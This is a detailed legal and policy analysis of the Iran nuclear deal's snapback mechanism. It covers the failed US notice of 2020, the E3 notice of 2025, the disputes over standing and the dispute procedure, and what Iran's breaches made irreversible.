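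Iran's cut in monitoring in February 2021 may have done more damage than any single enrichment step. In August 2020 Iran had argued, in a text carried by its state news agency IRNA (2020), that its measures had not affected the IAEA's monitoring and that talk of proliferation risk was therefore irrelevant. The cut six months later removed the basis for that argument.

Enough of the deal survived that negotiators spent April 2021 to February 2022 trying to restore it. The E3 say that Iran refused proposals in March and August 2022 and kept making demands beyond the deal's scope. It is hard to say how much Iran's steps contributed to the failure, because the American withdrawal had already taken away most of what Iran gained from the deal. Iran's promise to resume its commitments was also never really tested, since nobody met its demands.

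### What Iran could reverse

When Iran announced the fifth step, Zarif wrote that all five were reversible, according to The Iran Primer. Nine days later the E3 said that Iran's actions had "increasingly severe and non-reversible" implications. Both were partly right, because Zarif was describing the steps themselves and the E3 was describing their implications.

Iran could reverse its physical buildup more easily than it could undo what it had learned. It could dilute its enriched uranium or ship it abroad, as the JCPOA already required for any surplus, and it could take centrifuges out of service. *Iran's Evolving Nuclear Program and Implications for U.S. Policy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, accepts this but warns that Iran's new knowledge could make a one-year breakout time unattainable. Each advanced centrifuge does the work of several IR-1s, so a country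 that knows how to build and run advanced centrifuges needs fewer machines, can reinstall them sooner and can hide them more easily.

Iran gained that knowledge by using the machines. The Institute for Science and International Security's *A Comprehensive Survey of Iran’s Advanced Centrifuges* notes that when Iran began enriching to 60 per cent, it chose the IR-4 and IR-6 over models it had more experience operating. By late May 2025, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), 46 cascades (linked groups of centrifuges) of advanced machines and 36 cascades of IR-1s were enriching uranium at the main Natanz plant. The deal had allowed 30 cascades there, all IR-1s.

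In 2015, putting surplus centrifuges into monitored storage had been enough. The same institute later estimated, in a report covered by JNS, that a renewed deal would not keep breakout time at twelve months unless Iran destroyed its advanced machines. In *Coming Up Short*, the blogger strategicsimplicity calculated that even a deal that removed all the stocks and installed centrifuges would now give a shorter breakout time than the JCPOA did, though the blogger calls these calculations crude.

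Some of this learning would have happened anyway. The JCPOA let Iran test single advanced machines from the start, and would have let it test up to 30 IR-6 and IR-8 centrifuges from mid-2024, after eight and a half years. Iran gained the knowledge sooner by breaching the deal, and it also gained experience of production on a scale that the deal would not have allowed by then. The EU was more careful than the E3 had been in 2020 and called the implications irreversible only "in the case of R&D activities". A state that resumed AI development under a suspension clause could similarly reverse only some of the effects. It could delete a trained model, but its researchers would still know how they had built it.

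Iran also could not restore the missing inspection records. It removed the IAEA's remaining JCPOA cameras and monitoring equipment in June 2022. The agency reported in 2025 that it had permanently lost continuity of knowledge about Iran's production and stocks of centrifuges, their rotors and bellows, heavy water and uranium ore concentrate. If Iran had then offered to return to the 2015 limits, inspectors could have counted the centrifuges it showed them but would have had no reliable total to compare with that count. After the Israeli and American attacks of June 2025, inspectors could not account for the enriched uranium either, although the growth of that stockpile had been the easiest of Iran's steps to reverse.

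## Who may give notice: the American attempt of 2020

By the summer of 2020 Iran was exceeding most of its main nuclear limits, and any state still in the deal could have cited that as grounds for a snapback. The United States wanted to trigger one, but it had left the deal two years earlier. The dispute that followed was therefore about whether the United States was still a "JCPOA participant State", the only kind of state that may give notice, and who had the authority to decide that. It had little to do with Iran's conduct.

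### From the arms embargo to the notice

The UN embargo on arms sales to and from Iran was due to end on 18 October 2020, and the Trump administration wanted to keep it. On 14 August the Security Council voted on an American draft that would have extended the embargo until the Council decided otherwise. Only the United States and the Dominican Republic voted for it. Russia and China voted against, and the other eleven members abstained. Larry Johnson, a former UN assistant secretary-general for legal affairs, points out in *Pompeo’s Attempt to “Snapback” UN Security Council Sanctions on Iran* that the Russian and Chinese votes did not count as vetoes, because the draft was seven votes short of the nine it needed.

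The Europeans had abstained even though they also disliked the expiry. Germany's delegate told the Council that Iran had repeatedly sent weapons to Yemen, Lebanon, Syria and Iraq, but that the draft had no chance of winning enough support. The speech appears in *Germany opposes U.S. interpretation of UN Security Council resolution 2331 (2015)* (Talmon, 2021), the fullest independent account of the episode.

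Six days after the vote, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo tried to use the snapback, which would revive the old embargo along with the other sanctions and which Russia and China could not veto. The US ambassador sent his notice to the Council with a covering letter, *Letter dated 20 August 2020 from the Permanent Representative* (Craft, 2020). Pompeo listed six breaches, including enrichment above 3.67 per cent and excess heavy water, and cited an IAEA report for each. He gave notice "as one of the JCPOA participants identified in paragraph 10" of Resolution 2231. Although the United States had not opened a dispute procedure itself, he cited the one that France, Germany and the United Kingdom had opened in January as evidence that states had first tried to settle the matter.

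The E3 objected within hours. By 21 August, thirteen of the fifteen Council members had written to reject the notice, and only the Dominican Republic supported the United States. Niger, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, South Africa and Tunisia wrote jointly that the deal and the resolution were "inextricably linked", so a state that chose to leave the deal could not invoke the resolution (United Nations, *Letter dated 20 August 2020 from the Permanent Representatives*, 2020).

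### Two presidents decline to act

The Council's president that August, Dian Triansyah Djani of Indonesia, had already taken a side. He had signed his government's objection, *Letter dated 21 August 2020 from the Permanent Representative of Indonesia* (Djani, 2020), which denied that the American letter was a notification. On 25 August, at the end of a meeting on the Middle East, he told members that he saw no consensus and was "not in the position to take further action". The US mission replied that it was "on firm legal ground", according to Rudaw. Kelly Craft told the other members that they were "standing in the company of terrorists", according to The Iran Primer.

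Members had ten days to submit a draft resolution to continue sanctions relief, but none had done so when the period ended on 31 August, so the task fell to the president, Voice of Indonesia reported. The next day the presidency moved to Niger, whose ambassador, Abdou Abarry, had also signed a letter against the notice. The Jakarta Post's *New UN council president stands by dismissal of US sanctions move* (2020) quotes him as saying "We're staying with this decision". He also told reporters that he felt no obligation "at this moment" to introduce a draft, according to BloombergQuint's *UN Security Council Head Won't Remove Hurdle to U.S.'s Iran Plan*.

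The other members had a good reason not to submit a draft themselves, because doing so would have implied that the notice was valid. The United States could then have vetoed the draft and claimed that the sanctions were restored under anyone's reading of paragraph 12. BloombergQuint noted that Washington could try to get a draft introduced in order to veto it. Washington never did, perhaps because it did not need a vote on its own reading, or because a vote would have put its isolation on record, or both.

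### The sanctions that most states ignored

On 19 September Pompeo declared that "virtually all" the old UN sanctions were back. Two days later the United States told the Council in its *Letter dated 21 September 2020 from the Permanent Representative* (United Nations, 2020) that they had applied since midnight Greenwich Mean Time on 20 September, even though nobody had introduced a draft resolution or voted on one. Craft added in the letter that the process never required a consensus, and she demanded that the UN Secretariat take steps to re-establish the 1737 Committee and its panel of experts.

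Secretary-General António Guterres had already declined to act on the UN's Iran sanctions. He wrote that there appeared to be "uncertainty" about whether the process had ever begun, and that it was "not for the Secretary-General to proceed as if no such uncertainty exists", according to The Business Standard's *UN chief says no action on UN Iran sanctions due to 'uncertainty'*. He offered the Secretariat's support once the Council had clarified the position, according to the record of the United Nations' *Letter dated 19 September 2020 from the Secretary-General* (2020), but the Council never clarified it.

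Israel welcomed the American declaration, but few others acted on it. Talmon reports that the Secretariat did not change its web pages on sanctions. The E3 repeated that the notice was "incapable of having legal effect". The arms embargo ended on schedule on 18 October.

Washington could still punish foreign companies under its own laws and threatened to do so. *United States Fails to Secure Multilateral Snapback Sanctions Against Iran* (2021), an account in the *American Journal of International Law*, notes that European firms that gave in to such threats risked breaching the EU's law against compliance. But the United States already had this power before August 2020 and did not need a UN snapback to use it.

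On 18 February 2021, a month after Joe Biden became president, the acting US ambassador, Richard Mills, told the Council that the United States "hereby withdraws" its three letters on snapback (Associated Press, via VOA). In those letters the United States had given notice, defended its right to do so and announced the result. American officials said they wanted to "strengthen our ability to work with allies and partners", according to JINSA's *2021 Letter to the UNSC Reversing Snapback*.

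The withdrawal contradicts the earlier American position. If the sanctions had returned in September 2020, a letter could not have lifted them five months later. The thirty-day period for withdrawing a complaint had long passed, and the Trump administration had insisted that only the Council can change a Council resolution. Mills's letter makes sense only if the sanctions never came back, and he wrote that they "remain terminated", according to the summary of the United Nations' *Letter dated 18 February 2021 from the Chargé d'affaires a.i* (2021).

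### A list of names

Washington's legal memorandum of 21 August relies on the wording of paragraph 10, where the Council listed the participants by name, including "the United States", and then labelled them "JCPOA participants" in brackets and quotation marks. Craft argued that this label is a defined term, "fixed in content and fixed over time". The Council could have reserved the right of notice for states "currently" participating, or for states in full performance of their commitments, but did not. It narrowed the group only once, by adding the word "State" in paragraph 11 to exclude the European Union, and Craft took this as proof that the drafters had considered who should hold the right.

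In the memorandum, Craft then separated the resolution from the deal. She wrote that the JCPOA was a political arrangement that bound nobody, so any participant could stop performing it without breaking international law. The Council had "endorsed" the deal and "called upon" states to support it, and those verbs do not create legal duties, but the snapback is in the binding part of the resolution. On this view, President Trump's withdrawal from the deal in May 2018 could not alter a right that the Council had granted.

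Craft illustrated the point with a 2020 resolution on Mali, in which the Council defined "the Malian parties" as the government and two armed coalitions. She argued that no UN member could declare that one of the three had ceased to be a Malian party. That is surely right, but the example does not fit very well. It concerns other states declaring that a party has left, whereas Trump himself had announced the US departure in a memorandum headed "Ceasing U.S. Participation in the JCPOA".

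A group of 22 international lawyers made the main reply in *Note on The United States' Claim to Activate the Snapback Mechanism* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2020). They argued that the Council had not made anyone a participant. The United States became one by joining the deal, and the Council then attached certain rights to participation. In their view, the United States lost both the status and the rights when it stopped taking part. They noted that it had attended no meetings under the deal since May 2018. On the day of the withdrawal, John Bolton, then Trump's national security adviser, told reporters that "we're out of the deal". In August 2020 he wrote that it was "too cute by half" to claim that the United States was still in the deal for some purposes only.

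Johnson added that paragraph 10 is merely descriptive, because the Council "encouraged" the listed states to use the deal's dispute procedure and did not "decide" that any of them had a permanent status. Richard Goldberg, a former White House official who had worked on Iran, replied in *Debunking the Legal Argument Against a U.S. Snapback* (2020), published by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute. He wrote that a definition in a non-binding sentence can still govern binding sentences that use the term, and that the drafters would have had no reason to define the term if its everyday meaning was enough.

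Goldberg is right about the first point and less convincing on the second. Drafters often use a label to avoid repeating eight names, but a label made from an ordinary word keeps some of its ordinary meaning. Suppose a club's rules list eight founders, call them "the members", and let any member summon a meeting. If one founder resigns and then tries to summon a meeting, most people would say that the founder is no longer a member, even though the rules still include the name. Paragraph 10 also gives the lawyers some support, because in it the Council encourages the participants to do things that a state outside the deal cannot do.

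Still, on the wording alone, the United States probably had a slightly better case. The Council had named it as a participant and wrote nothing about what would happen if a named state left. Talmon, a law professor in Bonn with no stake in the American campaign, thought the position "not without its merits", because "participating" differs from being a "participant".

Taken too far, the lawyers' reading might also have let Iran escape the snapback by leaving the deal. Paragraph 10 refers to complaints about non-performance "by another JCPOA participant", and on this reading a state that leaves is no longer a participant. The best answer is that paragraph 11, the binding one, requires only the complaining state to be a participant.

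### What the right of notice was for

Craft insisted that the meaning of the resolution depended on its text "and that text alone". But the International Court of Justice said in a 1971 opinion, which the 22 lawyers cite, that readers of a Council resolution should also consider the discussions that led to it and any other circumstances that help to establish its legal consequences. The American case is much weaker if readers also consider the resolution's purpose.

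Weller (2020) argues in *The Controversy about the Iranian Nuclear Sanctions Snapback* that the clause exists to enforce the deal and is "not a tool to destroy it from the outside", partly because the snapback is the last stage of a dispute procedure that only current participants can use. Limiting the right to participants also makes practical sense, because a participant that gives notice puts its own gains from the deal at risk and so has some reason to hesitate. By 2020 the American government wanted the deal to end, so the risk that restrained the Europeans was an attraction for Washington.

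The United States also had an argument from the clause's purpose. Goldberg pointed out that President Barack Obama had promised that "no other state can block our ability to snap back those multilateral sanctions". Talmon similarly describes the clause as a way to preserve the permanent members' veto over the Iran sanctions. In 2015 the United States agreed to end UN sanctions that it could have kept in place by veto, in exchange for the snapback. On this view, the right to give notice compensated the United States for a permanent concession, since the old sanctions did not return when it left the deal in 2018.

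That is the best case for a right that outlasts membership, but Obama was describing the powers of a country inside the deal. In Foreign Policy's *Don't Let Iran Blow Up the U.N. Security Council* (2020), Goldberg conceded that the drafters had not provided for a participant leaving and that the American right might result from an oversight. He thought this made no difference, which is true if only the wording counts. But the drafters' aims hardly support a right they created by accident.

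All the remaining participants, Iran included, reaffirmed on 1 September that the United States was no longer a participant. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because they all wanted to save the deal. Talmon suspects that Germany and other American allies cared more about saving it and opposing Trump's "maximum pressure" policy than about reading the resolution correctly. Goldberg attributed the Russian and Chinese position to a wish to sell arms.

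Some who rejected the American claim did not object to a snapback itself. In *The U.S. v. the rest of the world*, published on Völkerrechtsblog, Jan-Phillip Graf concluded that the United States could not give notice and urged the Europeans to give it themselves. Weller observed that the White House could "easily" have ended the deal by staying in it and using the snapback. According to Johnson, the United States could still have regained its standing by revoking the 2018 memorandum and lifting its sanctions again. The same facts about Iran would have supported a valid notice from a country still in the deal, or from the United States two years earlier if Iran had been in breach then.

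### Can a state keep rights under a bargain it has disowned?

Several objectors went further and argued that the United States had forfeited its right by breaking its promises. They relied on one sentence from the Court's 1971 opinion on Namibia. South Africa had governed that territory, then called South West Africa, under a League of Nations mandate. It refused to accept UN supervision, and the UN ended the mandate in 1966. The Court found that South Africa's continued rule was illegal. It reasoned that a party that "disowns or does not fulfil its own obligations" cannot keep the rights it claims under the same relationship.

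The Court was describing "the international relationship thus established", meaning the mandate, although its principle is attractive and seems to fit a government that reimposed its sanctions and then demanded that others restore theirs. The 22 lawyers misquote the phrase as "international relations", which sounds more general. FDD's *FAQ* (2020), published before the notice, pointed out that the sentence was about mandates. The cases also differ because the UN had formally ended South Africa's mandate before the Court gave its opinion, whereas no UN body had formally ended the American right to give notice.

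Washington mainly replied that it had disowned no legal obligation. It argued that leaving the JCPOA broke no law if the deal was not binding, and that it was still observing the binding parts of Resolution 2231. Craft added that those who invoked the principle were happy for Iran to keep its benefits under the resolution despite its illegal arms transfers.

Johnson and Graf tried to close the gap by arguing that the American sanctions violated Resolution 2231 itself. This is doubtful, because the Council ended the UN's own sanctions in paragraph 7 but did not order any government to lift its national ones. The promise to lift American sanctions is in the JCPOA. Weller thought the promise might have acquired legal force anyway, because Iran had relied on it or because the Council had incorporated the deal into its resolution. Those arguments are respectable, but they need more steps than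 the argument that a state stops being a participant when it leaves a deal.

Under the related doctrine of "clean hands", a state guilty of illegal conduct may lose the right to complain of similar conduct by others. Two retired American ambassadors, Pickering and Luers, relied on it in their memorandum *What You Should Know about “Snapback”*, but acknowledged in a footnote that the International Court of Justice has "not explicitly endorsed the principle". They could point to decisions that follow its logic, such as a 1937 opinion by one judge of the Court's predecessor. The judge wrote that a state that continually fails to perform a shared obligation should not profit when the other side fails in the same way. The doctrine also shares a difficulty with the Namibia argument, because both require the American withdrawal to have been illegal.

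Estoppel avoids that difficulty. It stops a state from contradicting its earlier statements once others have relied on them, whether or not it has broken the law. The United States had certainly contradicted itself, but reliance is harder to show. Pickering and Luers asserted that the other participants had all relied on the American departure, but did not say what any of them would have done differently. A good example would have been if Iran had exceeded its limits believing that Washington could no longer give notice.

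In their formal objection, the E3 argued only that the United States had ceased to be a participant. Russia and China argued this too, but added that the United States had forfeited its right to give notice by disowning its own obligations. The E3's choice looks prudent in hindsight, because opponents of their own notice used the forfeiture argument against them in 2025.

### Who decides whether a notice is valid

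Goldberg's objection to how the Council handled the notice is stronger than his case for American standing. The Council's president, Djani, had a duty to submit a draft resolution and no express power to reject a notice. Goldberg argues that Djani should have treated the notice as valid until a member moved to reject it, and that by ignoring it he let a non-permanent member weaken a permanent member's veto.

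Not every notice can be presumed valid, because somebody has to check that the sender is qualified. If Belgium, which was on the Council in 2020 but was never a participant, had sent the same letter, the president would have been right to set it aside without a vote. The United States, however, was on the list of participants and had a serious argument. The power to dismiss an obviously unqualified sender does not necessarily include the power to settle a real dispute about qualification, especially when the president's own government has joined one side. Because the presidency rotates, chance also determined who made the decision. Had the Dominican Republic held the presidency that August, it might well have submitted a draft for the United States to veto.

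A Council vote would have been more orderly, but the United States could have defeated it. Procedural decisions need nine votes, and no permanent member can veto them. If Russia had moved to declare the American notice invalid and called the motion procedural, the United States could have objected that it was substantive. By a practice going back to the founding of the UN, the vote on whether a motion is procedural is itself open to a veto. The United States could therefore have vetoed the finding that the motion was procedural, and then vetoed the motion. Diplomats call this the double veto, and FDD's *FAQ* gave it in July as the reason nobody could take away the American right.

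Johnson thought that opponents could get around an American double veto. The Council must adopt an agenda at the start of every meeting, which takes nine votes. If seven members abstained, the meeting would end before it reached the American complaint. This had happened in March 2018, when a proposed briefing on human rights in Syria won only eight votes. A double veto would not have helped the United States, because a veto cannot supply missing votes. Johnson's other suggestion, a motion to postpone the question indefinitely, needed nine votes in favour and was more exposed to the double veto.

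But neither manoeuvre could settle whether the notice was valid. If it was, the thirty days were running and the sanctions would return even if the Council refused to meet; otherwise, the Council had nothing to block. Johnson accepted that Washington would announce a snapback whatever the Council did, and predicted that most states would ignore it.

Johnson argued that the other participants should decide who counts as a participant. They knew the deal best, and their meeting of 1 September came closer to a collective ruling than anything the Council did. As a general rule, though, this would give the accused state and its friends a say in who may accuse it. It worked in 2020 because America's closest allies agreed with Iran that the United States was no longer a participant.

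Officials and governments settled the question in practice by not acting. Restoring the sanctions required a committee, a panel of experts and states willing to enforce them, and Guterres would not begin the process without instructions. He described this as waiting for clarification, but waiting favored those who opposed restoring the sanctions, because the sanctions were off when the argument began and so stayed off.

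Talmon, who thought the American reading had merit, was more troubled by this process than by its result. A majority had in effect interpreted a binding resolution through letters to the Security Council's president, without a public debate or a formal decision. One result was that nobody established why the notice had failed. All thirteen objectors held that the United States had left the deal. Russia and China added that it had forfeited its rights by breaking its promises, and Indonesia added that complaints should first go through the dispute procedure. Djani, speaking as president, said only that there was no consensus.

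## What must be shown first: the European notice of 2025

France, Germany and the United Kingdom had never left the Iran deal, so their opponents could not repeat the argument that had defeated the United States in 2020. When the three governments gave notice on 28 August 2025, the dispute shifted to what a participant must do before using the snapback. Paragraph 11 of Resolution 2231 requires only that the participant believe Iran is in significant non-performance. Iran, Russia and China argued that the three governments must also have completed the deal's dispute procedure, negotiated in good faith and kept their own promises.

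### The evidence against Iran

Beutin, Dharmadhikari and Woodward (2025) delivered the notice to the Security Council in *Lettre datée du 28 août 2025*, with a letter in which their foreign ministers listed seven grounds. The ministers took almost all their facts from the IAEA, and mostly compared its reports of November 2019 and 31 May 2025.

| Subject | Limit in the JCPOA | November 2019 | May 2025 |
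| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Enriched uranium | 202.8 kg | 372.3 kg | 8,413.3 kg |
| Highest enrichment level | 3.67 per cent | 4.5 per cent | 60 per cent (408.6 kg) |
| Fordow | No enrichment | Enrichment restarted | Advanced centrifuges enriching to 60 per cent |
| Heavy water | 130 tonnes | 132.7 tonnes (February 2020) | Unknown, as inspectors had lost track of it |

The ministers gave the stockpile as 8,413.3 kg of uranium hexafluoride, but that figure is almost certainly the weight of the uranium alone. The limit for hexafluoride is 300 kg, which would put Iran at 28 times the limit. The E3's letter of 8 August said "more than 40 times", which is right only if the figure counts uranium alone. The ministers also equated the 408.6 kg at 60 per cent with over nine "significant quantities", the IAEA's measure of the material that might be enough for one bomb. For highly enriched uranium,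 that is 25 kg of uranium-235. A stock of 408.6 kg of uranium at 60 per cent contains nearly ten such quantities, while the same weight of hexafluoride would contain fewer than seven. The mislabelled unit did not weaken the European case, since Iran was far over the limit on either measure.

The remaining grounds concerned centrifuges and inspections. In the August letter the E3 accused Iran of operating "thousands" of new advanced centrifuges. Iran had also stopped applying the Additional Protocol and a rule requiring it to tell inspectors about new nuclear facilities at the planning stage. The IAEA no longer had a continuous record of Iran's centrifuges and could not give assurance that the programme was peaceful.

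Some of these grounds are much more serious than others. Iran had exceeded its heavy water limit by about 2 per cent, but it was also the only state without nuclear weapons that was enriching uranium to 60 per cent. The ministers did not say which breaches were significant by themselves, and Resolution 2231 did not require them to. They hardly needed to decide how serious a breach had to be to count as significant, because their list included the 60 per cent material.

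Iran's representative told the Council that Iran "has not breached" the deal, according to UN Press' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. Iran did not base this defence on different figures. Russia's representative, Polyanskiy, had already argued that Iran's reductions in its commitments since 2019 were lawful remedies for the American withdrawal, so they could not count as significant non-performance. Better measurements would not have settled the dispute, because the two sides disagreed about whether the limits still bound Iran.

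Barbara Woodward, the British ambassador, told the Council that the resolution required only that a participant notify it of what the participant believes is significant non-performance. If she was right, the E3 could have sent a one-sentence notification without evidence. Their evidence still helped them in the Council, where Denmark and Slovenia cited Iran's non-compliance when they explained their votes.

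### The IAEA board's finding

The E3 also had a formal finding against Iran, though it concerned a different agreement. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board of Governors declared Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It was the first such finding in 20 years, according to Michigan Public's *Iran says it will create a new uranium enrichment facility* (2025). Nineteen members voted for the resolution, Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against it, and eleven members abstained. AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025) indicates that the other two members of the 35-member board were Paraguay and Venezuela.

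The board faulted Iran for failing since 2019 to cooperate fully over "undeclared nuclear material and activities at multiple undeclared locations", as quoted in the Kyabram Free Press. Iran could not excuse this by pointing to the American withdrawal, because its safeguards agreement binds it whether or not the nuclear deal survives. The finding also could not by itself justify a snapback, which concerns only commitments under the deal. The ministers did not include the finding among their seven grounds.

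The finding was also less independent than the inspectors' reports behind it. The United States, Britain, France and Germany had drafted the resolution, and the three European governments gave notice eleven weeks later. For a reader who doubts the accusers, the inspectors' measurements are therefore stronger evidence than the vote.

The board would normally have referred Iran to the Security Council next. It did not vote to do that until September 2026, although its members had been considering it since the June finding, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The Europeans could use the snapback to avoid both the delay and the veto.

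Iran responded to the June vote by announcing a new enrichment site "in a secure location", and Israel attacked the next day. The E3 later added the site to their list of breaches. Riccardo Alcaro of the Istituto Affari Internazionali, a research institute in Rome, writes in *The Tragic Irony of the E3's Snapback Move on Iran* (2025) that the Europeans expected the finding to make Tehran more willing to compromise, but that its most direct result was to give Israel a stronger justification for the attack. Israel must have prepared an operation of that size well before the vote, so the finding probably affected the justification more than the decision to attack.

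### What inspectors could see after the strikes

When the attacks began, the IAEA stopped all its inspection work in Iran for safety reasons, with Iran's agreement (IAEA 2025, September report). The fighting lasted until 24 June, and Iran's parliament then passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. Inspectors returned in late August, but only to the Bushehr power plant, where they carried out two inspections on 27 and 28 August (IAEA 2025, November report). The European notice also came on 28 August.

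The E3 therefore based their case on Iran's programme as it had been before the war. The IAEA later estimated that Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent had grown to 440.9 kg by 13 June (Liechtenstein, 2025, *Iran Increased Stockpile of Near Weapons-grade Uranium Before Israeli Attack*). Nobody outside Iran could say where that material was in August, or how much of it the bombing had buried or destroyed. According to Davenport (2025), in *European Countries Move to Restore UN Sanctions on Iran*, Iran appeared to have stopped enriching uranium because the strikes had damaged its plants.

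Iran was very probably still in breach on the day of the notice. It said it had moved the 60 per cent stock after the first Israeli strikes, which suggests that at least some of the stock survived, and Iran never claimed to have returned to the limit. The E3 acknowledged the damage to the programme but maintained that Iran's non-performance continued.

It is harder to assign blame for the missing inspections. Iran had cut them back in 2021, and the ministers wrote that the IAEA had lost track of parts of the programme "even prior to" the strikes. But Israel and the United States had then bombed the sites, which gave Iran a reason to hide what was left. As Alcaro points out, if Iran disclosed the location of its uranium, they might bomb that too. The E3 wrote that they had taken no part in planning or carrying out the attacks. Iran's obligations under its safeguards agreement continued, but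 its refusal to show inspectors the material was weaker evidence that it intended to build a weapon than it would have been before the strikes.

### Why the procedure takes 35 days

The most technical objection was that the E3 had not completed the dispute procedure in paragraph 36 of the JCPOA. The procedure's time limits are 15, 15, 15 and 5 days, which add up to 50, but two of the 15-day steps take place at the same time, which gives the 35 days that commentators usually cite. In the text that the UN Security Council (2016) published, the Advisory Board does its work "in parallel with (or in lieu of)" the ministers' review, and the drafters then call the steps up to that point "this 30-day process". Sedehi describes the steps one after another, which would give 50 days.

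| Step | Time allowed | Latest day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Joint Commission considers the complaint | 15 days | 15 |
| Foreign ministers review it, the Advisory Board gives an opinion, or both | 15 days | 30 |
| Joint Commission considers the Advisory Board's opinion | 5 days | 35 |

If neither side asks for an Advisory Board, there is no opinion to consider, so the last five days have no purpose. The participants can also extend the commission's and the ministers' periods by consensus, and the deal sets no limit on how often or for how long (Kluwer Arbitration Blog, 2020). The complaining state can refuse an extension, so the accused cannot use one to stall.

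The timetable has gaps. Polyanskiy complained that paragraph 36 does not specify when the countdown begins, which days count or how a complaint moves from one stage to the next. The Joint Commission's rules, published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), give the coordinator up to a week to convene a normal meeting. If the first 15 days start when the complaint arrives, almost half of them could pass before anyone discusses it.

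### How far the E3 took their complaint

The E3 referred Iran to the Joint Commission on 14 January 2020. Josep Borrell, its coordinator, acknowledged the referral the same day, but officials told Asharq Al-Awsat that it was unclear when the 15 days should start, because Iran had not recognised the process. On 24 January Borrell announced that the participants had agreed, "notwithstanding differences on modalities", that they needed more time, and that the timeline was extended.

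Early in February he extended it indefinitely. *Europe to Avoid Taking Iran Nuclear Dispute to U.N.* (Emmott, 2020) reports that the Europeans wanted to avoid a strict deadline that would oblige them to go to the Security Council. At that point they were using the procedure to keep Iran in the deal and did not want to bring the sanctions back.

The Joint Commission met on 26 February and recorded "serious concerns" about Iran's nuclear commitments. In July Iran filed its own complaint against the Europeans. Borrell (2020) acknowledged the complaint and again reported agreement that more time was needed, so each side now had a complaint pending with no fixed end date. Officials met in September and December, and the foreign ministers met on 21 December. The ministers' notice quotes the chair's statement from the February meeting, in which the chair called the meeting a follow-up to Borrell's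 announcement. This conflicts with Sedehi's claim that the Joint Commission never convened after the European referral.

So both the commission and the ministers had discussed the complaint. The E3 do not mention a request for an Advisory Board, which either side could have made but neither had to. However, the procedure had not formally ended. Security Council Report says the E3 suspended it, and they do not claim to have told the coordinator, before going to the Council, that the extension was over.

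### Had the E3 exhausted the procedure?

Russia argued that the procedure had never started, because the Joint Commission had not decided to activate it and the participants had reached no consensus. This part of the objection is weak. Under paragraph 36 any participant "could refer" a complaint, with no decision by the others. If activation needed consensus, the accused could block every complaint. The participants had also agreed to extend the timeline, and there would have been nothing to extend if the procedure had never begun. In its *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), Iran's Mission to the IAEA insists that Iran, Russia and China explicitly rejected the European referral. The "differences on modalities" in Borrell's statement may refer to that rejection, but it is hard to reconcile with their agreeing to more time.

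The indefinite extension is a better argument for the Russian side, because a period left open-ended since February 2020 has not obviously expired. The E3 answered that they had negotiated "far beyond the requisite period", including seven rounds of meetings with Iran in the year before the notice. The E3's reading seems fairer, because no complaining state would agree to an extension if doing so meant permanently losing the remedy.

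The E3 could have avoided most of this argument by making a fresh referral in July 2025, when they were already threatening a snapback. A referral on 24 July would have completed its 35 days on 28 August, the day they gave notice. Iran would have rejected it, and Russia would have repeated that the procedure had too many gaps to be started. The E3 may also have feared that a second referral would look like an admission that the first had lapsed. But it would not have delayed their notice, and their opponents would have had to argue that nobody could use the procedure at all.

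The objection was more awkward for the Europeans because, as Sedehi points out, the E3 had used the same exhaustion argument in 2020 to deny that Iran could reduce its compliance. A single sentence in paragraph 36 requires the same steps before a party either suspends its own commitments or notifies the Council.

Woodward's answer gets around this only because the Council wrote a separate rule for notices, in paragraph 11 of the resolution, and did not mention the procedure there. The distinction is defensible, though convenient. The E3 also answered that they had used the procedure and that the coordinator had confirmed it. That answer is consistent with what they told Iran in 2020, and their ministers gave it the most space in the notice.

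### The E3's own promises

Iran also argued that the Europeans had lost the right to complain. In *Letter from Seyed Abbas Araghchi Minister of Foreign Affairs*, sent to the UN Secretary-General, Araghchi (2025) described participant status as "a dynamic condition contingent upon good faith compliance". Russia and China relied on the principle they had used against the United States in 2020, that a state cannot claim rights under an agreement it has disowned.

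Iran's main accusation was still that it had never received the trade it was promised. The E3 again pointed out that they had lifted sanctions and set up a trade company, INSTEX. Araghchi called INSTEX "inadequate and symbolic", and complained that the Europeans had in practice gone along with American sanctions. The European attempts to support trade did fail, but that did not amount to disowning the deal.

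Iran had a more precise complaint, that the Europeans had refused to lift sanctions on schedule in October 2023. That refusal is hard to reconcile with the E3's statement in the notice that they had "consistently upheld" their commitments. They could defend it as a use of the deal's other remedy, but that defence also assumes that the dispute procedure had been completed. If it had, the Europeans were entitled both to keep the sanctions in 2023 and to give notice in 2025. Otherwise, Iran has a good argument that they broke the deal first and then gave an invalid notice.

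Even a proven European breach would not necessarily have voided the notice. Sedehi notes that the International Court of Justice has repeatedly refused to dismiss claims at the preliminary stage on the ground that the claimant had "unclean hands", although it has left room for the argument later in a case. Araghchi's test, that only a fully compliant state may complain, would also disable the snapback when it was needed, because nearly every participant in a failing agreement can point to something that the others have not done.

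### Thirty days of bargaining

In July 2025, before giving notice, the E3 offered to extend Resolution 2231 and its snapback clause for a limited period, which Alcaro puts at six months. In return, Iran would have to restore the inspectors' access, account for its highly enriched uranium and resume talks with the United States. Araghchi rejected the idea in a letter the day before the notice, arguing that the resolution had to expire on time and that an extension would set a bad precedent (Iran's Foreign Ministry).

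The first two conditions concerned the conduct that the E3 were complaining about. The JCPOA did not require the other condition, talks with Washington, and the United States had bombed Iran two months earlier. Iran wanted a guarantee against further attacks during any talks, which the Europeans could not give. But the E3 were asking for far less than full compliance. Kelsey Davenport told Just Security that restoring full compliance within thirty days was unrealistic, partly because the strikes had created problems for inspectors.

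Russia offered an extension without conditions. Its first draft resolution, circulated on 24 August, would have extended the deal and Resolution 2231 to 18 April 2026 but barred the Council from any substantive discussion of them in the meantime. European and American diplomats objected that this would stop anyone from using the snapback. Russia and China removed the clause by 28 August, according to Security Council Report. From then on, both sides proposed to keep the snapback available for longer but disagreed about what Iran should do in return.

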